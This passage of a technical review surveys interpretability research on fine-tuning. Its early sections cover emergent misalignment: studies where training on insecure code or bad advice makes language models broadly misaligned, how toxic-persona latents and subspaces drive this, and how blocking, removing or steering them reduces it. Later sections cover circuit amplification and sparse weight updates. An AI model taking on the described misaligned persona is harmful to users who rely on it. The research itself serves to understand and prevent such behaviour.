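Their ranking also covered only latents that had become more active. A follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest, latent #-1, is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering it back up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, many of the latents that best restored alignment when raised did little to misalign the original model when lowered. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it.

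The first study identified the toxic persona as a place to intervene. The follow-up found another that worked at least as well for restoring alignment. The two may still be connected, since changing either could affect the other in later layers.

### Blocking the latents during training

If a few latents carry emergent misalignment, preventing them from changing should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an existing autoencoder for the output of its 20th layer. They selected latents in three stages:

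1. They compared the original model with a misaligned version and took the latents whose average activation had risen or fallen the most.
2. They kept latents that could make the original model misaligned when steered one way and make the misaligned model better when steered the other way.
3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining latent and ranked the latents by the largest effect they could get within a limit on incoherence.

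They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. Write $z_k$ for a latent's activation in the model being trained and $z_k^{\mathrm{orig}}$ for its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same token. The penalty, averaged over the response tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{block}}=\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\mathrm{orig}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\mathrm{orig}}-z_k)^2$$

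where $K^+$ contains the selected latents that had risen in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that had fallen. If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the original model, an increase to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a decrease to 0.8 adds nothing. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents using bad financial advice, then tested the penalty on six kinds of training data. With $\lambda=13{,}000$, emergent misalignment was 93% lower on average than with no penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by a relative 4.14%. The training task was to give bad advice in one field, and the models still learned to do this but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. This is good evidence that the narrow behaviour doesn't require the broad one. Penalising the latents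 found with financial data also worked in other fields, which suggests that the different datasets cause misalignment in a similar way.

The protection did not last when training continued. Nadaf reports that misalignment returned by the second pass through the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report evidence consistent with rerouting, in which the model produces the same effect through other latents or layers. The model has many ways to do this because the penalty covers only a small set of latents in one layer.

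Misalignment returned even though the latents were blocked, so fine-tuning can produce it without relying on them. This doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning bypasses them, because the penalty discouraged the use of those latents.

### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, differences in the residual stream reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four fields, including medicine and code, Nadaf reduced these differences to a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The subspaces overlapped with each other 657 times as much as random ones would.

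The main test removed the persona subspace from the residual stream at every step of fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, removing it means replacing $h$ with

$$h-UU^{\top}h$$

Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model and removed it from a model after fine-tuning. Each test had a random control.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
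|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model | Misaligned answers rise from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Removed after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Misalignment rises by 1.6% |

The last row is closest to the necessity tests researchers use for neurons. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%, so the subspace probably accounts for a substantial part of the finished model's misalignment, but the rest may depend on other mechanisms. Removing the subspace during training instead tests whether misalignment can form without it.

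The random control for removal is weak because a few random dimensions out of 5,120 usually carry very little of the model's activity, so removing them should change almost nothing. The comparison with 20,000 random neurons in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* has a similar weakness. Nadaf acknowledges not running a control matched for activity.

Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure prevented misalignment specifically or left the model unable to portray any bad character. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty was gentler, and their models kept most of the narrow behaviour.

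The experiments also produced a result that weakens Nadaf's claim that fine-tuning recruits the persona because the data reveal bad intent. Betley and colleagues had found that the misalignment caused by insecure code largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course. In Nadaf's experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the security-course version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the gradient of the first training step. This doesn't affect the results of removing or adding the subspace.

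### Low-rank or full fine-tuning

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Nadaf used only low-rank adaptation and cautions, citing Drake and Eberstadt (2026), that the training method may matter. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with low-rank adaptation and with full fine-tuning, and collected 800 answers from each resulting model. After low-rank adaptation, 3.4% of the answers (about 27) were misaligned, compared with 0.3% (two or three) after full fine-tuning.

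The internal change also differed between rank-1 adaptation and full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt measured the average shift in the residual stream and compared it with a misalignment direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned responses. The cosine similarity was +0.17 with rank-1 adaptation and −0.10 with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona. Both values are modest, since a cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the squared length of the shift lies along the misalignment direction.

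Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to the capacity of the two methods. On their account, the persona is a shortcut that makes insecure code more probable. A low-rank update has little capacity to encode the details of the task, so training relies on the shortcut, while full fine-tuning can teach the model to write the code without it. The learning rates also differed (0.00001 for most low-rank runs and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning), so rank was not the only thing that changed.

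Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent emergent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on openly harmful medical advice, about 24% of its answers were misaligned. They also say that Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning in all their experiments, where insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. The data, the model and the training method all seem to affect whether the persona becomes active.

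The method of suppressing the persona also matters. In a fully fine-tuned model, steering away from the persona direction while training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in matched random directions left it at or below the original level. According to the explanation Nadaf reports, subtracting the direction gives training something to compensate for. Suppose steering subtracts 5 from the model's position along the persona direction, and training responds by adding 5. When the steering stops, the extra 5 remains. Removing the direction entirely, as Nadaf did, sets the position to zero whatever the model adds.

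### Three attention heads shared by three models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that write to a misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. For each copy, they calculated the direction at layer 23 from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the residual stream towards the direction.

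Each model had 368 eligible heads, and three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the lists were random, even one head would appear on all three less than once in 1,000 attempts. But the lists could overlap for reasons unrelated to misalignment. The three copies started from the same weights and trained with the same random seed, and their directions came from the same response pairs, which the medical model had written. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth copy on good medical advice but don't report a ranking of its heads. If the same heads ranked highly in that copy, they might be heads that change whenever this model learns to give advice.

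The causal test gives stronger evidence. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the outputs those heads produced in the original model on the same text. As controls, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Unchanged | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
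|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Reverting the selected heads removed 41% of the misalignment in the medical model and about 75% in the other two, without making the answers less coherent. In each model, the selected set also did better than all ten random sets, but a set with no special role would do that about once in 11 tries. The experiment also used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and the random heads were not matched to the selected heads for how much their outputs had changed.

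The shared heads were partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the receiving model's preference for a fixed set of misaligned responses over aligned ones. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own. This supports the idea that the heads have a common function across models, although the models did not generate any text in the test.

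Haseeb and Tahir say they have not established completeness (that no other important components remain) or minimality (that each of the five heads is needed). After they reverted the heads, 11% to 23% of answers were still misaligned, and because they reverted all five together, they did not test whether each one is needed. Copying the five heads into the original model produced only 22% to 52% of the full shift towards the misalignment direction, and they don't report whether this made its answers misaligned. As they note, the heads may also be passing on a change from earlier layers, which could include MLP neurons that this search did not cover.

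### One mechanism, several routes or an effect of the method

Several results suggest that different datasets cause misalignment through a shared mechanism. The same latent became more active in GPT-4o whether the bad data concerned code, health or cars, and latents selected with financial advice blocked misalignment from other subjects in Llama. Nadaf also found that three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had shifted in very similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. In each case, though, the models were fine-tuned from the same original model. They may share a mechanism because they inherited the same representation of a reckless or malicious speaker, which a different model might organise differently.

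Models that share a representation may still become misaligned by different routes. Subtracting the toxic persona latent reduced misalignment much more in models trained on insecure code than in those trained on bad legal advice. Restoring the assistant latent also suppressed misalignment, and blocking selected latents eventually stopped working. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways and activated different mixtures of the ten latents. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and had higher activation of a latent for sarcasm in fiction. The routes could still meet in later layers, which would explain why different interventions can all reduce misalignment.

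These findings can be generalised only so far, because the training method affects the results. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from one family of models and from low rates of misalignment, but it is a serious reason not to assume that low-rank experiments show what full fine-tuning does. Nadaf also cites a report by Schreiber and Goldstein that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models. The most plausible explanation is that these models already represent a malicious or reckless character, which some kinds of fine-tuning strengthen and which can influence answers through more than one set of components. To test whether the training method changes which components are involved or only how strongly they act, researchers could train the same model with low-rank and full fine-tuning until the rates of misalignment matched, then revert the same attention heads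 in each version.

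## Does fine-tuning amplify existing units or create new ones?

Fine-tuning normally keeps the same neurons and attention heads, so a "new" unit can only be an old one with a different function. Often that function also seems to predate fine-tuning. The hallucination signal was present before instruction tuning, and steering brought out the toxic persona in a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained on bad data. But base and instruct models share few of their top refusal neurons.

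### Four hypotheses and their predictions

Under amplification, existing units perform the same function more strongly or more often. Under rerouting, units keep their functions but exchange information along different connections. Fine-tuning may also recruit more units for an existing function, such as an extra attention head that starts copying names as its neighbours do. It may also create a new mechanism that computes something no part of the base model computed.

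| Hypothesis | Base model's circuit, run alone in the fine-tuned model | Circuit found afresh in the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned activations copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Matches the whole fine-tuned model | Same units and connections | The old units' activations reproduce the gain |
| Rerouting | Falls short if restricted to its old connections | Same units, different connections | Early units may have no effect, because later ones don't yet read them |
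| New units, old job | Falls short | Old units plus others that pass the same tests | The old units reproduce only part of the gain |
| New mechanism | Gains little or nothing | Units that compute something new | Little effect, except from units close to the output |

Fine-tuning may both amplify existing units and create new ones. The answer also depends on the size of the unit, because an attention head can keep its place in a circuit while training changes what it reads. Most of the evidence comes from studies that examine attention heads and either leave the MLP blocks intact or treat each block as a single unit, so it is only indirect evidence about neurons.

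### A wrapper around an old capability

The strongest claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place comes from very small models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Among other tasks, it learned to count how often "a" appeared. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared once more than "a", so the model could count "b" correctly by counting "a" and adding one.

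Models were most likely to learn this shortcut when only 0.1% of the counting questions in pre-training had been about "b". Jain and colleagues fine-tuned such models at a low learning rate, then pruned the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a", while accuracy on "b" fell. They call these neurons a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an intact capability. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the model's internal activations.

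They also retrained the model to count "a". The old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if pre-training had often covered "b", and in about 3,000 steps if it had rarely done so. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" in pre-training needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The old skill therefore gave the model a modest head start in the case where the wrapper appeared.

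Jain and colleagues found a similar head start in language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, using three methods at two learning rates each. In four of the six resulting versions, 31% to 69% of the stories still had a twist, so there was little lost behavior to recover. The other two had dropped to 12%, the same rate as a control model whose pre-training data contained no twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, their rates were 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%.

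Jain and colleagues built a shortcut into the data for the counting experiment, so it does not show that fine-tuning always produces a wrapper. With a higher learning rate and data in which the shortcut sometimes failed, the model learned to count "b", although pre-training had barely taught it to. The wrapper is also new in one sense, because nothing in pre-training had required the model to add one to the number of "a"s.

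### Entity tracking in Llama

Prakash and colleagues studied a larger model on a more natural task. Their prompts described objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B answered 66% of the prompts correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat (low-rank adaptation) and FLoat (full fine-tuning), answered 82% correctly, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

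A circuit of 72 attention heads was found in Llama. The test set every other head to its average output and left the MLP blocks intact. The same 72 heads were then tested in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
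| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%, so the old circuit clearly survived. Prakash and colleagues report that this circuit recovers 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but that figure includes the 66 points Llama already had. The old heads alone account for 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and the remaining 9 require other heads. For FLoat, the old heads account for 6 points. With 500 test questions, these differences are uncertain by a few points, but the old circuit probably supplies less than half of the gain by itself.

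When Prakash and colleagues ran a new circuit search on Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. To find out what the heads did, they copied activations from altered prompts and checked whether the answer followed the object, the box's label or the object's position in the list. In every model, some heads identified the position of the right object, others passed this position to the end of the prompt, and a final group fetched the object at that position. The added heads seem to have the same functions as the original heads in their group.

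They then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also produced a large gain. Like other patching results, this shows where the improvement passes through, but not where it begins.

The copied heads also came from the larger circuits, which include the newly recruited heads. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of strengthening old heads from that of adding new ones to the circuit, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that both contribute. It can't rule out rerouting either, because the 72-head test allows information to pass between the heads along any connection.

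### Stronger heads and new recruits in GPT-2

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) measured how much the newly recruited units add. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model has to supply the name that appears only once. They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) from the right name's. Before fine-tuning, the average difference was about 3.5.

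After each period of training, they searched for the circuit again and compared the new circuit's score with the original circuit's score in the same fine-tuned model. The difference is the contribution of the new heads. The last column shows this difference as a fraction of the model's total gain.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Model's score | Contribution of new heads | Approximate share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
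| 1 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 43% |
| 3 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 10 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 25 | 19.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.8 | 0.4 | 2% |

New heads mattered at first, but almost all of the later gain came through the original circuit. For example, one of the existing heads that copy names attended much less to the wrong name after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues also found heads that changed roles. Head 10 in layer 10 had been a backup that took over when the main copying heads failed. After three epochs, it copied names routinely, and its direct contribution to the score rose from 0.4 to 1.8. It's debatable whether this head was amplified or recruited, since it could already copy names but seldom did.

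Fine-tuning even strengthened heads that make the correct name less likely. This doesn't fit well with the idea that fine-tuning simply selects useful parts, though these heads may serve another purpose, such as preventing overconfidence.

The experiment was well suited to finding amplification because GPT-2 could already do the task. A logit difference of 3.5 means that the model assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Raising the difference to 26.8 increases that ratio but can add few correct answers.

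If a circuit only needs strengthening, it should be possible to improve a skill by training that circuit alone. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (December 2025) tests this idea in mathematics. Its method finds the tokens where a model's reasoning goes right or wrong, identifies the components responsible, and updates only those, sometimes as few as 1.59% of the total. Accuracy rose by up to 11.4%, with little effect on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. Updating these components is evidently enough to produce an improvement, but, as with the editing experiments of Hase and colleagues, this doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would have used the same ones.

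### Learning tasks the base model fails

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies were more likely to find amplification because they chose tasks that models could already do. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and five kinds of mathematics problem, including sequences and least common multiples. The model's accuracy was 16% to 40% before fine-tuning and 79% to 100% after full fine-tuning.

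Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the connections between components and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They repeated this at successive checkpoints during low-rank fine-tuning, counting separately how many units and how many connections entered or left the circuit each time. They then divided each average count by the size of the first circuit to get a rate of change. In the three tasks they highlight, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for units. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganising connections, as the rerouting hypothesis proposes.

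This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. If training replaces 19 of a head's 20 connections, the rate of change for connections rises, but the head still counts as unchanged. Connections near the cut-off can also drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, and the rate counts both changes. We would therefore expect many kinds of change, including small random ones, to produce a higher rate for connections than for units.

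A practical test gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, giving a higher rank (32 instead of 8) to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank. Accuracy on sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%, and the other three tasks improved by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The changes in connections identify layers that matter for learning, but layers chosen by changes in their units might have worked equally well.

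Wang and colleagues also trained the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. It solved 0.9% of these before training and between 60% and 67% after low-rank fine-tuning. They combined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division. They found that 470 of the combined circuit's top 1,000 connections were also in the top 1,000 for the two-step problems. The circuits for the two simpler tasks already shared 357 connections with each other, so the extra overlap is modest, but it fits the idea that a model can build a skill it lacked partly from existing pieces.

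### Predicting which parts will matter

If fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing components, ranking them by importance before training should identify the ones that matter afterwards. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a version of this prediction in Mistral-7B. They scored every weight by its estimated effect on a task, then trained only the top 20%. They call each weight a neuron, so their results concern individual weights, not hidden units. The table shows accuracy after training on logic, language understanding and arithmetic.

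| Weights trained | Logic | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 43.8% |
| Top 20% before training | 87.5% | 95.5% | 55.8% |
| Top 20% after a brief trial | 92.8% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Top 20% by predicted importance | 98.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

The ranking made before training was no better than chance for logic and only 12 points better for arithmetic. The brief trial used 1% of the data, one pass and 1% of the normal learning rate, yet it improved the choice of weights considerably. To get the last row, Chen and colleagues extended the trial's small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, by a factor $K$ and estimated each weight's later importance $E$:

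$$E_{\text{after}}\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac12\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here $S$ is the gradient of the importance score with respect to the model's weights, so the formula tracks how the score changes in the direction training has started to move the weights. They averaged the result over ten values of $K$.

These results count against the simplest form of amplification, in which a model's current circuit predicts where it will learn. But they measure how well different sets of weights can be trained, not how much each set contributes after ordinary fine-tuning. Training all the weights gave only 15.7% in arithmetic, far below the result for training a random 20% of them. This suggests that the training settings suited sparse updates and may have affected the other comparisons too.

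### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

The kind of training may also affect how much of the old circuit survives. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and compared a supervised version with one trained by reinforcement learning. For each model, they learned a mask to find the smallest set of its 576 attention heads that could still change the answer to match an altered question.

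The base model's circuit had 297 heads, the supervised model's about 265 and the reinforcement-trained model's about 296. Supervised training produced a cluster of heads that were both necessary and sufficient for much of the behaviour, while reinforcement learning left the behaviour more evenly distributed across heads. At the highest scores on the new task, the reinforcement-trained model kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than the supervised model did. It also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs differed more from the base model's.

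Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving circuits may protect a model against forgetting. But overlap is hard to interpret when a circuit includes half of all the heads, because many heads would overlap by chance. Overall, the supervised model's circuit contained 52% of the heads in the base model's circuit, while 265 heads drawn at random would contain 46%. The reinforcement learning model's circuit contained 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance. The overlap after supervised training was therefore only slightly above chance, and about 5 points of the 16-point gap between the methods would be expected because the reinforcement learning circuit is larger.

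The search itself may cause some of the turnover. Repeating it on the unchanged base model would show how much the mask varies without training. It is also unclear what the experiment compared. According to the method description, reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, but the training curves show both methods starting with the base circuit fully intact. If the description is right, reinforcement learning must have restored heads that supervised training had dropped. The study covers one model and one new task, so it is better evidence of a difference between these two training runs than of a general rule.

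### Similar activations, different latents

Sparse autoencoder latents can change a lot even when overall activations change little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared each with the original on the same text. The residual streams had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers examined. Chopra then passed them through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. For the copy trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of the latents in layer 22 was only 0.557.

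Chopra interprets this as hidden rewriting beneath a stable surface. The surface was less stable than the cosine suggests, though. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by

$$\sqrt{2-2(0.96)}\approx0.28$$

or 28% of their length. A latent stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a shift of that size could switch many latents on or off. A random shift of the same length would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

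Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changed more features in an early layer than in a late one (30 versus 10). These totals come from the selection method, which took ten features for each unusual direction of change and found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. The other tasks' totals are also ten times their numbers of directions. The finding is therefore based on four directions and is weak evidence of how many features changed.

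As in the search for the toxic persona, the autoencoder could represent changes only with the latents it already had, so the drop in similarity fits any of the four hypotheses.

### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

A crosscoder gives new features a chance to appear by learning from both models at once. It reads the base model's activation vector $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ and the chat model's $h^{\mathrm{chat}}$ on the same token, and computes one shared set of latents:

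$$f_j=\max\!\big(0,\;e_j^{\mathrm{base}}\!\cdot h^{\mathrm{base}}+e_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\mathrm{chat}}+b_j\big)$$

Each latent has two output directions. The crosscoder uses $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ to rebuild the base model's vector and $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$ to rebuild the chat model's vector. If $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ is close to zero, the latent helps rebuild only the chat model's vector, and a researcher may conclude that fine-tuning created the concept.

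Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. The usual training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it can make shared concepts look chat-only in two ways.

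In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty reduces its recorded strength there to zero. Suppose a latent has $f_j=1$, its concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and $\mu=0.4$. For a concept of strength $a$, the crosscoder learns the length $s$ that minimises $(a-s)^2+0.4s$, which is $a-0.2$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.2. The crosscoder therefore records 0.8 for the chat model and exactly zero for the base model, so a concept that fine-tuning only amplified looks new.

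In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with two latents, one for each model. The penalty is the same as for a single shared latent. One latent with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of $1+1=2$, and the total is also 2 for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each of length 1, that always fire together. The chat-only latent then looks like a new concept, although the base-only latent represents the same concept in the base model.

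Minder and colleagues check for both problems by finding the multiple $\beta$ of a chat-only latent that best fits some part of the base model's activations:

$$\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}-y(x)\big\rVert^2$$

To test for complete shrinkage, $y$ is the base model's reconstruction error, which should contain the missing concept. To test for decoupling, $y$ is the reconstruction itself, because the concept should be there instead. Each $\beta$ is then compared with the corresponding value for the chat model. A latent that fits both models about equally well isn't specific to chat.

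When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, both problems were severe in the standard crosscoder. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of latents active per token. This limit doesn't push short directions to zero, and it discourages representing one concept with two latents because that uses two of the limited places instead of one. The corrected crosscoder produced far fewer latents that wrongly appeared specific to the chat model, and found more that really were. These included latents for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request, and they had causal effects on the model.

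This is the best evidence here that chat training adds new directions, but it doesn't show that any neuron is new. Neurons that already fired in the base model can write in a new direction by firing in a different combination. A chat-only latent could also reflect an ability that the base model has but didn't use on the comparison text.

### From "the old circuit is still there" to "nothing new was learned"

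The findings on entity tracking and name copying invite an argument with four premises:

1. The fine-tuned model still contains the base model's circuit, and its parts do the same job.
2. That circuit accounts for the improvement.
3. Any units added to it do the same job as the old ones.
4. A model that does old jobs with more units, or stronger ones, has learned nothing new.

There is good evidence that the old circuit survives fine-tuning for the two tasks. In Goat and FLoat, the original heads scored more than 70%, while random ones scored almost zero, and they responded to altered prompts as they had in Llama. The evidence that old circuits survive in general is much weaker. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that overlap after supervised training was little more than chance, and Jain and colleagues found that raising the learning rate could weaken an old skill.

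Whether the existing circuit accounts for the improvement from fine-tuning depends on the task. In GPT-2 after long training, it probably does, since new heads supplied only about 2% of the gain. The old heads alone produced just 7 of the 16 points gained in Goat, so the circuit doesn't account for the improvement there. A circuit can reproduce most of a fine-tuned model's performance and still explain less than half of the improvement, because the model had most of that performance before fine-tuning.

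The claim that added units do the same job is only as reliable as the tests of what those units do. Prakash and colleagues tested for three functions, and one of the four groups of heads in Llama responded to none of them, so they labelled that group by where its heads attended. Tests could miss an added unit with an unfamiliar function in the same way. The wrapper added in the counting experiment clearly did something different, because it turned the old answer into another one.

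The last premise is false on any ordinary meaning of learning. Pythia went from solving fewer than 1% of two-step problems to solving about 60%, and that would count as learning even if every part it used had existed before. Strengthening a unit can also produce a behaviour that never appeared in the base model, if the unit's effect was previously too weak to change the output. The survival of a circuit does suggest that the old behaviour may be easy to bring back, which the experiment with plot twists tested directly.

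Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion would hold only for tasks the base model could already do. Wang and colleagues studied harder tasks, but they tested each checkpoint's circuit only in that checkpoint. Running the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model and measuring accuracy would show how well the original circuit can perform tasks that the base model could barely do.

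## Why few changed weights do not mean few changed neurons

Researchers can also compare two models without running them, by subtracting one set of weights from the other. After reinforcement learning, most of the differences are zero, but this does not mean that only a few neurons have changed. Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, and even a truly sparse update would usually change some of the weights in almost every neuron.

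### Most stored weights stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models with the versions they had been trained from. The models were trained with seven methods, including DPO, which is counted in the paper as reinforcement learning. The share of weights left unchanged ranged from 68.5% in DeepSeek Math 7B to 96.0% in a version of Eurus 7B. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

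Almost every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and only the normalisation layers hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank (99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum), so they affected almost every direction of a matrix's input. A sparse update can have full rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with non-zero values all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, though only 0.024% of its entries are non-zero. A rank-16 LoRA update, by contrast, usually changes every entry but has a rank of at most 16.

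Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the original model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. Average scores were 1.6 points higher for DPO and 2.4 points higher for PRIME than after full training, so the other weights evidently didn't need to change.

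They also report that the retrained models were almost identical to the fully trained ones, with 94.0% of weights matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of that agreement was guaranteed, because a weight that did not change in full training and was frozen in retraining must match. If 77% of the weights fell into this group for PRIME, as in the released model, only about 59% of the rest matched. All the weights matched at a tolerance ten times looser, but reinforcement learning changes weights so little that the model before fine-tuning might nearly match too.

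Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged in two other models. These comparisons relied partly on public models, so learning rates and other settings may also have differed.

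### What rounding hides

All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so neighbouring values differ by 1/256 to 1/128 of the weight. If an update is smaller than half that gap, the weight rounds back to its old value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight.

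Suppose that a weight is 0.01953125 and that each training step raises it by 0.000003. The next bfloat16 value is 0.01965332, which is 0.000122 higher, so the weight has to rise by more than 0.000061 before it rounds up. After 20 steps, it still rounds to 0.01953125. On the 21st step, the stored value jumps by 0.000122, about twice as far as the weight has actually moved. If the weight were a tenth as large, its stored value would change after only three steps.

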